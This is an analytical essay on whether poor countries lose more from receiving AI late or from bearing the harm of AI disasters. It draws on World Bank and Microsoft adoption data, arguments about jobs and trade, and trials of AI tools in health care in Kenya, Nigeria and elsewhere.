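# How the benefits and catastrophic risks of AI are divided between rich and poor countries

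## Two ways that poor countries could lose from AI

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, known as frontier models. Governments in poor countries had little part in deciding how fast those companies should go or how carefully they should test, but their citizens will live with the results. One worry is that useful AI will reach poor countries late, or hardly at all. The other is that something will go badly wrong with AI and poor countries will suffer most. Both worries came up when governments met in Geneva in July 2026 for a United Nations dialogue on AI. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) described the central question as whether AI can benefit all of humanity safely, fairly and without catastrophe.

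### The claim about arriving late

Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, makes the first claim in his foreword to the bank's *World Development Report 2026*. He writes that developing countries should "leave it to the rich world to agonize" about the possibility that AI brings humanity to ruin, and should worry instead about coming late to a technological revolution for a second time.

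At the start of the Industrial Revolution, Britain was roughly four times richer per person than India, and by the end of the 20th century it was ten times richer. Gill concludes from this that countries lose more by staying out of a new technology than by adopting it. He also thinks AI is unusually cheap to adopt. A country doesn't need its own giant model or data centre, because small models can run offline on ordinary hardware, and farmers and nurses can get knowledge that is scarce where they live by text message or voice call.

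Gill concedes a good deal. AI could close off call-centre work and entry-level office jobs, deepen dependence on foreign technology, strain electricity and water supplies, and help governments repress people. In his view these dangers strengthen the case for acting at once. A large-scale disaster caused by AI is not among them. When he writes that developing economies have "less to fear" than rich ones, the figures he gives are about jobs: AI could automate less than a tenth of theirs, against more than a third in high-income countries. (The Bank's press release, *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), has 4.5% against 14.2%, which is a different measurement but the same ordering.)

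So Gill's advice that poor countries leave catastrophic risks to rich ones needs another justification. He might mean that catastrophe is very unlikely, that poor countries can do nothing about it, or that rich countries will guard against it well enough to protect everyone. He does not say which, and this matters because the last reason assumes that rich governments will look after people who cannot vote for them.

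Others share his worry about lateness. Grigorian (2026) points out in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, a piece for the Center for Global Development, that indebted governments have little money to build their own AI industries but can still adopt AI. The Irish Times, in *AI might kill us all but we want it* (2026), reported hope among developing countries that they could skip entire stages of technology.

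But AI adoption depends on electricity and internet access. According to the World Bank, nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet. These schools will get AI late whatever anyone decides about the safety of frontier models. Only delays caused by caution are a reason to be less cautious, and missing infrastructure is a separate problem.

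### The claim about bearing the harm

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) makes the second claim. It argues that companies build highly capable AI mainly in rich countries, but that the harms will fall disproportionately on Global South countries with long-standing weaknesses, such as weak state institutions, recurring armed conflict, dependence on exporting products made with cheap labour, and high trust in technology. The paper covers AI that can do economically valuable work as well as people or better, and pursue long-term goals with little human help. Writing in December 2024 for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, Abungu and colleagues expected such systems in five to ten years. They describe six routes to harm, from lost export earnings to mass death.

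This claim applies to a poor country only to the extent that it has those weaknesses. The argument also differs across the six routes. On war and repression, Abungu and colleagues explain why a country with corrupt courts or an active insurgency would suffer more than Norway would. On mass death from misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals that conflict with human values), they argue instead that the deaths would be especially unjust where the technology mainly benefited somebody else. This is a point about fairness, because no country would have a disproportionate share of the dead if AI killed everyone.

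Unlike Gill, they think poor countries should share in the agonizing over AI. National rules can do little about software that people reach over the internet, since users can get around a block and the data centres may be abroad. Governments in the Global South should therefore try to influence frontier AI now, while companies are still developing it, by setting up expert groups and forming coalitions to press the companies and Western governments.

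### False alarms and missed dangers

Nobody can be certain in advance which AI systems are dangerous, so whoever decides whether to release one can make two kinds of error. They can restrict or delay a system that would have been safe (a false alarm), or release one that turns out to cause serious harm (a missed danger). People in poor countries lose from a false alarm when a useful tool comes later than it could have, and from a missed danger when the harm reaches them.

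Choosing under this kind of uncertainty involves what philosophers of science call inductive risk, the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence never settles a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that the strength required depends on how serious a mistake would be. We want much more evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered in passing what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required, before the first atomic test, for the hypothesis that no uncontrollable chain reaction would follow, and whether they had ever considered the question in those terms.

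One reply is that scientists should only report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Rudner answered that reporting a probability already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. This seems a little hasty, because deciding what to report can carry much lower stakes than deciding what to do. Douglas (2000) gives a better answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, which is that scientists have already made choices that lean towards one error or the other by the time a result reaches the people who decide.

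Douglas's example is dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of dosed rats in 1978, and over the next twelve years two other groups of experts re-examined slides of the same female rats' livers and counted different numbers of tumours. The last group, seven pathologists working at the paper industry's request, disagreed so much that they took majority votes. If pathologists call every borderline growth harmless, they make dioxin look safer than it may be, and weak regulation harms the public. Calling every borderline growth cancerous protects the public, perhaps at needless expense to industry. Douglas notes that with a given test, reducing one error increases the other. Only a better test reduces both, and better tests are expensive. A two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

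Someone who tests an AI model for dangerous abilities and gets an ambiguous result is in much the same position as those pathologists. The question is how much evidence of danger a company or government should require before holding the model back. Waiting does a lot of harm where a chatbot would stand in for a doctor who isn't there, which is a reason to require more evidence. But if an epidemic would overwhelm the hospitals, missing a danger also does a lot of harm, and that is a reason to require less. Both can easily be true of a poor country, so its poverty alone doesn't settle how much evidence to require. The answer depends on the sizes of the two losses and on how income changes the risk that people will reasonably accept.

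The decision also depends on whose losses the regulator counts. In the dioxin case, the factories and the people who might get cancer at least shared a government. But a regulator in Washington or Brussels who weighs only domestic losses will leave out patients in Malawi, both those who wait and those who catch the disease. The decision could therefore be too cautious for Malawi or not cautious enough.

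### Which countries count as poor

"Low-income" is the narrowest of the usual groupings. For the year to 30 June 2026, the World Bank applied it to 25 economies whose national income in 2024 was $1,135 per person or less, including Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Malawi, Sudan, Uganda and Yemen. It classed India, Nigeria, Kenya and Bangladesh as lower-middle-income, and Brazil and China as upper-middle-income. "Developing countries" usually means every country below high-income. The same list has 129 such economies, including China, which builds its own frontier models. "Global South" has no official membership. Abungu and colleagues count more than 130 countries in it and leave out China, Hong Kong, Macau and Singapore.

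These differences affect the evidence on both sides. Gill's foreword describes AI-assisted eye screening in Bangladesh, weather forecasts for farmers in the Indian state of Telangana and a mathematics tutor in Ghana. It also cites a medical tool in Nigeria as a warning about poor local fit. None of these four countries is low-income. Abungu and colleagues argue that people in the Global South trust AI more, but one of their main studies covers Brazil, China, India and South Africa, none of which is low-income. Their examples of foreign-supplied weapons do come from low-income countries, Sudan and Congo. Together, the two works provide rather little evidence about a low-income country such as Malawi.

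The low-income line is somewhat arbitrary. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) shows that it rose to $1,175 in July 2026 and that Togo moved above it. According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), the deciding factor was a census that cut the estimate of Togo's population by 11.7%, which raised income per person without making anyone richer. Ethiopia, one of Africa's most populous countries, was missing from the 2025–26 groups. The low-income group has shrunk from 30% of economies in 1987 to 11%, and many of the countries still in it are at war or have only recently stopped fighting. The average for "developing countries" is least informative about these places.

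### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Suppose a family lives beside a river. The hazard is the flood. Exposure depends on where the house stands, since the water will reach the low bank but not the hill. Vulnerability is how much harm the water does once it arrives, which is far more if the house is mud-brick and holds the family's savings than if it is concrete and insured. The family can move uphill or buy insurance, but it can do very little about the flood itself if somebody else runs the dam upstream.

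The companies that build and release frontier AI models have most of the control over whether an AI disaster starts. How far it spreads depends on what kind of disaster it is. An AI-driven cyberattack would have less to break in a country with few computerised hospitals and power stations, but a pathogen designed with AI's help could arrive on any flight. A country's catastrophic exposure is its expected loss from a large AI disaster, which is the likelihood that the disaster reaches the country multiplied by the harm it would do there. High vulnerability therefore doesn't guarantee a high expected loss, and most of what Abungu and colleagues establish concerns vulnerability.

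A government that puts AI into its clinics, courts and tax offices has more to lose when the AI fails. But if AI improves the clinics, the country is also less vulnerable to the next epidemic, whatever its cause.

### Why the claims are not opposites

Gill and Abungu could both be right. A country could wait years for a good diagnostic tool and then suffer badly in a disaster that the same technology made possible. They could also both be wrong. AI tools may do little good in a clinic without drugs or electricity, in which case getting them late would do little harm. The disasters may never happen, or may do most of their damage in rich, heavily automated economies.

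Each claim also needs a baseline, and Gill uses two. He compares developing economies with their own recent past when he writes that, even on the worst-case estimates, they would grow faster than they did in the early 2020s. His history of Britain and India compares poor countries with rich ones. A country can gain on the first comparison and lose on the second if it grows faster than before but falls further behind rich countries. The word "disproportionately" needs a baseline too. Harm might be disproportionate to a country's population, to its income, or to the benefit it got from AI. Even a disaster that strikes everyone equally can be disproportionate to the benefit a country got.

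The two claims conflict more in practice if the benefits and the dangers come from the same systems. If a small offline model can do most of what a rural clinic needs, a government could delay the riskiest frontier models without much harm to the clinic. But delaying a frontier model over a false alarm would also delay any useful tools that depend on it.

The facts that would decide between the claims are these:

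- who in poor countries already uses AI, and how much of the growth it brings reaches them;
- whether AI has improved health, schooling or harvests there when researchers measured the effect;
- how much people lose when access comes late, and how much of the lateness comes from caution about safety;
- how likely an AI catastrophe is to reach a poor country, and how badly it would hurt;
- whether foreign owners of models, chips and data centres could withdraw or reprice what a country has come to rely on;
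- what poor countries want, and whether they have a real chance to influence the decisions.

On the last point, Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) quotes the Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, telling the UN Security Council that developing countries cannot be "mere users" of technologies designed elsewhere. Facts alone won't settle how much risk people on very low incomes can reasonably accept in return for a benefit, or what those who create a risk owe to people who never agreed to it.

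## Who uses AI and where the economic gains go

To judge Gill's worry about lateness, we need to know how late poor countries are, which depends on whether we count availability, use, deep use or economic gain. AI is available to people who could use it if they wanted to. Deep use means using it for a large part of one's work or study, and the economic gain is the extra income or saved time that results. A shopkeeper in Lilongwe with a smartphone and a data bundle has much the same chatbot available as a lawyer in London, but she may ask it one question a month while the lawyer drafts contracts with it all day.

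AI has spread quickly to middle-income countries. According to the World Bank, lower-income countries adopted the steam engine widely about 80 years after high-income countries began using it. The lag was 40 years for electricity and 20 for computers and the internet. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, middle-income countries accounted for half of its traffic. But low-income countries made less than 1% of visits to generative AI websites in March 2024, according to an estimate cited in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026).

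### How many people use AI

Microsoft publishes the standard estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product (one that produces text, images or code on request) during a given period. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put the share at 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South. Microsoft's second-quarter figures, published in September, put the worldwide share at 18.8%, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026).

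| Period | North | South | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI adoption between the global North and South, which Microsoft calls a widening divide, has grown in percentage points. The ratio has barely changed, because the share of people using AI rose by about a quarter in both groups over the period. Microsoft's statement that adoption grew more than twice as fast in the North in early 2026 compares a rise of 2.8 percentage points with one of 1.3. Relative to each group's starting level, adoption grew by 11% in the North and 9% in the South.

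Both calculations are correct. The gap in points shows how many more people out of every hundred use AI in the North, and the ratio shows whether the South is growing at a similar rate from a lower start. Lateness may be better measured by how long the South takes to reach a level the North has already passed. In mid-2026 the South was well short of the North's 22.9% from early 2025. At its latest pace of 0.8 points a quarter, it would reach that level in the second half of 2028, a little over three years behind. That is much shorter than the lag for computers, although the AI figures count a person as a user after a single question.

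Microsoft's report doesn't list the countries in each group. But the world average of 17.8% in the first quarter lies about a fifth of the way from the South's figure to the North's, so the North must contain about a fifth of the world's working-age people. That is too few to include China as well as Europe and the United States. The South's average therefore includes China, at 16.4%, and India, at 17.6%, and these two populous countries raise it.

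For low-income countries alone, Microsoft's estimates range from 6.1% in Afghanistan to 11.4% in Gambia, with a simple average of about 9%. Microsoft appears to have made regional estimates and applied them to every country in the region, so its 10.9% for Malawi can't be treated as a measurement of Malawi itself. Angola, Madagascar and Mozambique have the same 10.9%. Twelve West African countries, including Niger and Nigeria, all have 10.1%, and their figures also matched in the two earlier periods. Sudan, which is at war, has the same 7.6% as Tanzania.

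*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that Microsoft bases the estimates on telemetry, the anonymised usage data that its products send back, and then adjusts for how many people have computers and how many use AI on phones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the data come largely from Windows users. They are a reasonable sample of the population in Norway, but in a country where people mostly go online by phone, Microsoft has to extrapolate from a small minority who own or work at a Windows computer. These people are probably richer and better educated than everyone else, which would push the estimate up. The method could also miss people who use a chatbot inside a messaging app, which would push it down. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that relying only on Microsoft's data may introduce bias.

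An independent measure shows a much wider gap between rich and poor countries. Liu and Wang, whose estimates the World Bank uses, counted visits to ChatGPT's website. They estimate that by April 2025 nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. An internet user in the richest group was therefore about 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in the poorest. By Microsoft's figures for the first half of 2025, working-age Americans were only about two and a half to five times as likely to use AI as people in low-income countries.

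Some of this discrepancy is easy to explain. Liu and Wang identified users by internet address, so they may have counted a rich person with a laptop and two phones more than once. They also measured only one product, and Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that people in Africa use DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot, two to four times as much as people in other regions. But Microsoft's estimates for low-income countries are still roughly ten times Liu and Wang's, and these differences seem unlikely to explain all of that gap. We don't really know how many people in the poorest countries use AI, even to within a factor of several.

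### What stops people from using it

Microsoft reports AI adoption alongside three things people need to use AI. In the South, 88.9% of people have electricity, 65.7% use the internet and 48.2% have basic digital skills, compared with 98.1%, 90.1% and 70.1% in the North. Dividing AI users by internet users gives about 31% in the North and 23% in the South, a ratio of 1.3, compared with 1.8 for the whole population. On these numbers, internet access explains roughly half of the gap in AI use.

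This is partly circular, because Microsoft uses internet access to calculate its adoption figures. Getting online also seems far from enough, since so few internet users in low-income countries had taken up ChatGPT in Liu and Wang's data. Misra and colleagues are more hopeful, and take how much connected people in poorer countries already use AI as a sign of considerable unmet demand.

Many people in developing countries have a mobile phone but not a smartphone. They can still use some AI tools by text message or voice call. The World Bank describes one such service, Ask Viamo Anything, which answers spoken questions over an ordinary call, so users don't need to read. But photographing a diseased leaf or working through a long document requires a better device.

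AI itself may make those devices more expensive. Data centres and phones both need memory chips, and the market researcher IDC forecast in December 2026 that demand from AI would raise phone prices and shrink the supply of phones under $200. Some of those phones may stay on sale at a higher price, for example $220 instead of $180, and people can also keep old phones for longer or buy second-hand. Still, by raising phone prices, the AI boom could hurt people who have never used AI and make it harder for them to start.

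Language is another obstacle. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* cites research finding that countries whose people speak languages common in AI training data have adopted generative AI at about twice the rate of others. In South Korea, AI use rose as models improved in Korean. On a benchmark based on the Korean university entrance exam, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Microsoft's estimate of the share of Koreans using AI rose from 25.9% in early 2025 to 40.6% in mid-2026. New government policies and a craze for AI-generated cartoons also contributed, so language explains only part of the increase.

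Korean has far more text online than most African languages. The World Bank reports that even the largest models perform much worse in African languages than in English or French, and that companies may not earn enough from fixing this to justify the work. Caution about safety at the frontier could prolong this gap, though it doesn't affect access to electricity or phones. If each new frontier model is better at Hausa or Chichewa than the last, delaying a release also delays that improvement, unless somebody adapts an existing model to the language first.

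### How deeply firms use it

The best evidence on depth of AI use comes from a World Bank survey of firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, with the United States for comparison. Across the six countries, 20% of firms used AI chatbots, against 34% in the United States. The gap was smaller among small firms (5 to 19 workers), at 17% against 24%, and much wider among firms with 20 or more workers, at 27% against 51%. Gill writes in his foreword that one in five small firms uses AI chatbots, but the chapter that presents the survey gives that figure for all firms.

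Most of this use is basic, such as looking things up, writing and translating. Only 10% of firms in the six countries use AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, or automate a process with AI, compared with 24% in the United States. But a firm doesn't need to be technologically advanced to start using AI. In Nigeria, 21% of firms that still keep their books mainly by hand use it in some form, mostly chatbots on a phone.

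The survey leaves out most workers in poor countries. It covers formal firms with at least five employees in manufacturing, construction and services, in six countries, none of them low-income. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, more than half are self-employed, and many farm.

Using AI doesn't guarantee a gain either. In Kenya, small business owners received advice from an AI mentor. Businesses that were already doing well improved, while struggling ones got worse. Owners of struggling businesses tended to follow generic advice even when it didn't suit their business, while the other owners kept asking until they got something more specific. If this pattern is common, AI will widen gaps among the poor as well as between rich and poor countries.

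### Jobs at risk and jobs improved

The World Bank estimates that AI could make 16.2% of jobs in developing countries significantly more productive, compared with 18.7% in high-income countries. Automation puts 4.5% of jobs at risk in developing countries and 14.2% in high-income ones. For every job at risk, AI could therefore improve 3.6 jobs in developing countries and 1.3 in high-income ones. This is the best statistical support for Gill's view that poorer countries have more to gain and less to fear.

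These figures, from the Bank's press release, are hard to reconcile with Gill's foreword. His one in six for improved jobs matches, and 4.5% is less than a tenth, as he says, but 14.2% is far below the third or more of jobs that he thinks AI could automate in high-income countries. The difference may be due to scope, since the press release refers to generative AI and the foreword to AI in general. Or somebody may have added the two categories together for rich countries, which gives 32.9%, but not for developing ones. Neither document explains the difference. The lower figures seem safer to use, and in both sets rich countries have at least three times as large a share of jobs at risk as developing ones.

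These estimates describe what AI could do. Researchers usually break an occupation into tasks and ask experts or a language model which of them AI can perform. One common index uses a list of tasks in Polish occupations, but a clerk in Uganda may do different tasks from a clerk in Poland. The estimates also don't account for whether workers will have the tools. Relative to total employment, high-income countries have about three times as many exposed jobs as low-income countries, but their rate of ChatGPT use is 36 times as high, according to Liu and Wang's figures. Many of the 16.2% of jobs that AI could improve will not change until the people doing them use it.

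The jobs at risk may also matter out of proportion to their number. Outsourced call-centre and back-office work for foreign companies employs about 1.3 million people in the Philippines. In Kenya, information technology, finance and professional services provided 2% of jobs but 19% of economic growth between 2006 and 2019. Jobs like these can be the main route into the middle class for young graduates with few other openings.

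So far, AI seems to have reduced hiring only in some countries and occupations. The World Bank cites a study of online job advertisements in 84 economies, which found that ChatGPT reduced vacancies for jobs that AI can easily replace in high-income countries. In the other countries, the average effect was small and not statistically significant. But in South Asia, monthly listings fell by about 20% for the white-collar occupations that AI could most readily replace. The overall slowdown in hiring there was larger among local branches of multinationals, which can move automated work across borders more easily, than among purely local firms. Online advertisements miss most hiring in poor countries, so they are an unreliable guide to the wider labour market.

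### Growth, profits and taxes

Economists often estimate AI's effect on the whole economy by multiplying the time or money AI saves on a task by such tasks' share of national output. The World Bank reports that Acemoglu (2024) used this method to estimate that AI would raise American productivity by a total of 0.66% over ten years. Other economists use the same method with more generous assumptions and get much larger numbers. When the Bank extended the calculation to 52 countries, the estimated gain in advanced economies was more than double the gain in developing ones.

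The Bank then applied these gains to potential growth in the 2020s, meaning the rate at which an economy can sustainably expand. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises the annual rate from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced economies, a gain of 2.4 percentage points, and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing economies, a gain of 0.8 points. If pass-through is the share of AI-driven growth at the frontier that reaches poorer countries, it is about a third in this scenario.

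Developing countries would grow faster than before, as Gill emphasises, and would still outpace rich countries. But their advantage would shrink from 2.9 percentage points a year to 1.3, so they would catch up at less than half the previous speed. Income per person would catch up even more slowly, because populations grow faster in poor countries. These figures assume that exposure and adoption stay at current levels, and part of Gill's point is that a country that adopts more AI should do better. The figures also cover developing economies as a group, so they largely reflect what happens in China and India.

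*The Global Impact of AI* (2025), by Cerutti and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund, estimates that AI's effect on growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income countries. The model accounts for how exposed each country's industries are to AI, how well prepared the country is to use it, and whether it can get the necessary data and technology. Better preparation and access would narrow the difference but probably not close it.

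Growth figures don't show who receives the income. Suppose an American bank pays a call centre in Manila to answer its customers. Most of the money goes to wages, which the workers spend and pay tax on in the Philippines. If the bank switches to an AI agent, it pays an AI company instead, probably also an American one. The Philippines loses the wages, the income tax and the foreign currency. The bank keeps the saving or passes it to customers in lower fees.

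A few industries in poor countries earn money from supplying AI. The World Trade Organization classes chips, electronics and data-centre equipment as "AI-enabling" goods, and their share of world trade rose from about 13% in 2023 to nearly 17% by the end of 2025. Low- and middle-income countries made about a third of these exports by value, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. Almost all of that third was split about equally between lower-middle-income and upper-middle-income countries, with next to nothing from low-income ones. Developing countries also have more than 3,600 AI start-ups, but fewer than 1% of them try to advance AI itself. Most adapt existing technology for other businesses, and those that use a foreign company's model pay part of their earnings abroad in fees.

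Measuring AI's benefits by profits can understate poor countries' share. A student in Uganda who gets a free explanation of photosynthesis from a chatbot benefits even though no company has profited from her. According to *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, schooling is the most common use of generative AI across countries, and it makes up a larger share of use in poorer ones. The benefit may eventually appear as higher wages, but it won't appear in this year's national accounts.

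### How automation abroad can make a country poorer

In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), Korinek and Stiglitz argue that labour-saving technology could reverse some of the gains developing countries have made from trade. Part of their argument concerns the terms of trade, the price of what a country sells abroad relative to the price of what it buys.

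Many poor countries have plenty of workers but little capital, so they export goods and services that take a lot of labour and import things like machinery, medicines and phones. If companies in rich countries find a way to do the same labour-intensive work with software, they will need less of the poor country's labour and pay less for it. The poor country can then lower its price or lose the business, and either way it earns less from exports and can buy fewer imports.

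For example, a country might sell 100 hours of call-centre work at $6 an hour and spend the $600 on three phones at $200 each. AI then lets clients do the same work for $4 an hour, so they refuse to pay more than that. The country now earns $400 and can buy only two phones. Its workers are as good at their jobs as before, but the country is poorer because someone else found a cheaper method. If the price of a phone also rose to $250, the $400 would buy only one.

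The world is richer overall in this example, because the same calls take less effort to answer. The winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. A government can arrange some of this compensation within its own country through taxes and benefits, but no government can tax an American bank's savings and send the money to Manila. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore think that both domestic policy and international rules would have to change.

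A country whose outsourcing exports fall in price could protect its wages by adopting AI itself. If each worker handles twice as many calls, a call centre can charge $4 for an hour's worth of calls and still pay good wages. This works less well if every outsourcing country does the same, because competition then lowers the price further. Poor countries could also benefit as importers, since AI may lower the price of things they buy from abroad, such as software and expert advice. The price of using a model as capable as the original ChatGPT fell from about $20 per million tokens in 2022 to a few cents in 2024. Whether a country loses overall depends on whether its export prices fall more than its import prices.

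The evidence from 2025 and 2026 partly fits the argument. The fall in South Asian job listings is roughly what Korinek and Stiglitz would predict for a region that sells office work, although it concerns the number of jobs rather than the price of the work. Demand from AI has so far helped countries that export electronics. If phone prices rise as IDC expects, the terms of trade of countries that import phones will worsen, but because of competition for memory chips rather than labour-saving technology. A proper test would track each country's export and import prices over several years and separate the effect of AI from everything else that moves them. Two years of data are not enough to do this convincingly.

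For most low-income countries, the argument is more about the future. They have few call centres to lose, and chatbots don't compete directly with farming and mining. But a country like Malawi might have hoped to follow the Philippines into outsourcing, and AI could close off that option first. If AI-driven robots eventually make manual work cheap too, these countries could also lose the chance to develop through garment manufacturing, which would be much worse.

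### People the economy stops noticing

A more radical worry is that many people will stop mattering economically even if no machine takes over their work. Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, consider what would happen if AI systems made most decisions about credit, insurance, supply contracts and government programmes. These systems would need records they could check, such as a stable identity, traceable payments and output of a standard quality. Lechuga López and Lara call people with these records "machine-legible". An informal trader who deals in cash would be invisible to the systems, even if she were hard-working and honest.

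An automated lender rejects a market trader because it can't estimate the risk of lending to her, and without a loan she can't build the repayment history she needs to be approved next time. While she is shut out of credit, office workers risk losing their jobs to automation because their work is already in a standard digital form. Lechuga López and Lara expect the exclusion to depend more on class than on nationality, with well-connected people in poor countries doing fine.

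In Lechuga López and Lara's worst scenario, AI removes the economic need for large human populations. Colonial powers needed the labour of the people they exploited, but an economy run by AI might need only a poor country's land and minerals. Its people would then have little bargaining power, because they would have no work to withhold. Lechuga López and Lara think it more plausible that today's inequalities will gradually deepen, but this would also weaken the position of anyone asking rich countries for a say over AI.

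They describe a mechanism but do not measure it, and so far some lenders have used AI to widen access to credit instead. In Kenya, the mobile-money service M-PESA applied AI credit scoring to records of payments and airtime purchases to reach 18 million people whom banks had not served. Lenders in India extended credit to more people by scoring their digital activity. The World Bank warns, however, that these systems can entrench exclusion if the data leave out women, informal workers and small farmers. For example, a credit score built on mobile payments does not help a trader who is paid in cash and owns no phone.

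## Measured effects of AI on health, schooling and farming in poor countries

Researchers usually run a randomised trial to find out whether an AI tool helps, since a health worker can consult a chatbot often without her patients getting any healthier. They choose at random who gets the tool, and later compare those people with the ones who didn't get it. Random selection makes the two groups similar at the start, so any later difference probably comes from the tool.

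The kind of AI tested also matters, because delaying frontier models does a clinic little harm if a smaller or older model will do. Predictive AI does one narrow job, such as estimating the chance that an X-ray shows tuberculosis, and is often cheap to run once trained. Large language models, which power chatbots, can attempt almost any task a person can describe in words. The language models in the best-known trials, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, were frontier models when they came out but are now old.

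### Reading X-rays and eye scans

Low-income countries have about one radiologist per million people, compared with 104 in high-income countries, according to the World Bank, so a clinic with an X-ray machine may have nobody to read the images. Software can do some of this reading, and the World Health Organization has recommended it for tuberculosis screening since 2021. The World Bank cites a trial in Malawi by MacPherson and colleagues (2021), in which computer-aided screening helped get patients onto treatment. The trial is unusual because it took place in a low-income country.

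Whether the software is worth buying depends on what a country would do without it. Raval and colleagues (2025) found that qXR, a commercial program, was more accurate and cheaper than having radiologists read X-rays in the Indian state of Maharashtra. Garg and colleagues (2025) studied Nigerian health camps with portable X-ray machines, and found that adding AI to a symptom questionnaire detected only eight more cases and significantly raised the cost of screening, largely because of the equipment and software licences.

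The software appears more cost-effective where it replaces radiologists than where there are none, even though places without radiologists need it most. But the cost per extra case leaves out some of the benefit. An X-ray can reveal tuberculosis in people who don't yet have a cough or a fever, and treating them early stops them from infecting others.

AI can also check photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, a leading cause of preventable blindness. In Bangladesh, Abramoff and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial in which clinics with AI screened 39.5% more patients a day. In Rwanda, patients were 30.1% more likely to follow up a referral when AI graded their photographs than when they had to wait for a person to do it. These figures measure screening and follow-up, which are only steps towards saving someone's sight. Referred patients still need to see an eye specialist,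 and better screening could simply lengthen the wait for one.

Subsidizing malaria drugs encourages people without malaria to take them. Dieci and colleagues (2024) studied a subsidy scheme in Kenya in which drug shops photographed malaria tests and an app used AI to verify the results, which let the scheme reward shops and customers for testing first and treating only confirmed cases. More people got tested, and the cost of treatment per person who had malaria fell.

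Everything in these examples is predictive AI. None of it needs a frontier model.

### Advice for health workers

Language models could in principle help with almost any illness. Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in Nairobi, has tested this more thoroughly than anyone else in Africa. Its patients usually see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. As an officer types notes, a tool called AI Consult sends them to GPT-4o, which flags possible problems.

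The first results came from *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), which studied nearly 40,000 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. Devex points out that OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, published the study jointly with Penda. Reviewers looked for errors in the written records and did not check whether patients recovered.

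In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failure within 14 days, the main outcome, was judged by experts and occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others.

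The two groups of officers saw different numbers of patients at each clinic. Adjusting for this changed the estimate from slight harm to a benefit of about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures to one more, so the tool may have made no difference, and a large benefit is unlikely.

Other results were better. Reviewers who read 2,000 sets of notes rated the diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when officers had AI. Patients in the AI group also spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, and running the model cost 4 cents a patient. The 4 cents doesn't include the computers, the electronic records or the staff who maintain them. Agweyu and colleagues decided to analyse spending only after the trial.

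A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) about a child she would have sent home if AI Consult hadn't prompted her to look again. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. Her account is compatible with the trial's result, because about 98% of patients in each group had no treatment failure, so a tool that occasionally rescues a very sick child would barely change the average. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial was also too small to rule out rare harms.

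Penda is also an unusually well-run network that audits its clinicians and gives them feedback. A worse clinic would have more mistakes for the AI to catch, but it might not have the electronic records that the tool reads.

A study in Kano, in northern Nigeria, helps to explain how AI can improve clinical notes without improving patients' health. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had community health workers examine 660 patients at two private clinics. Each worker wrote a treatment plan, received comments from a language model, and revised the plan. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient, so no one was treated on the AI's advice. Afterwards, the physician judged both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

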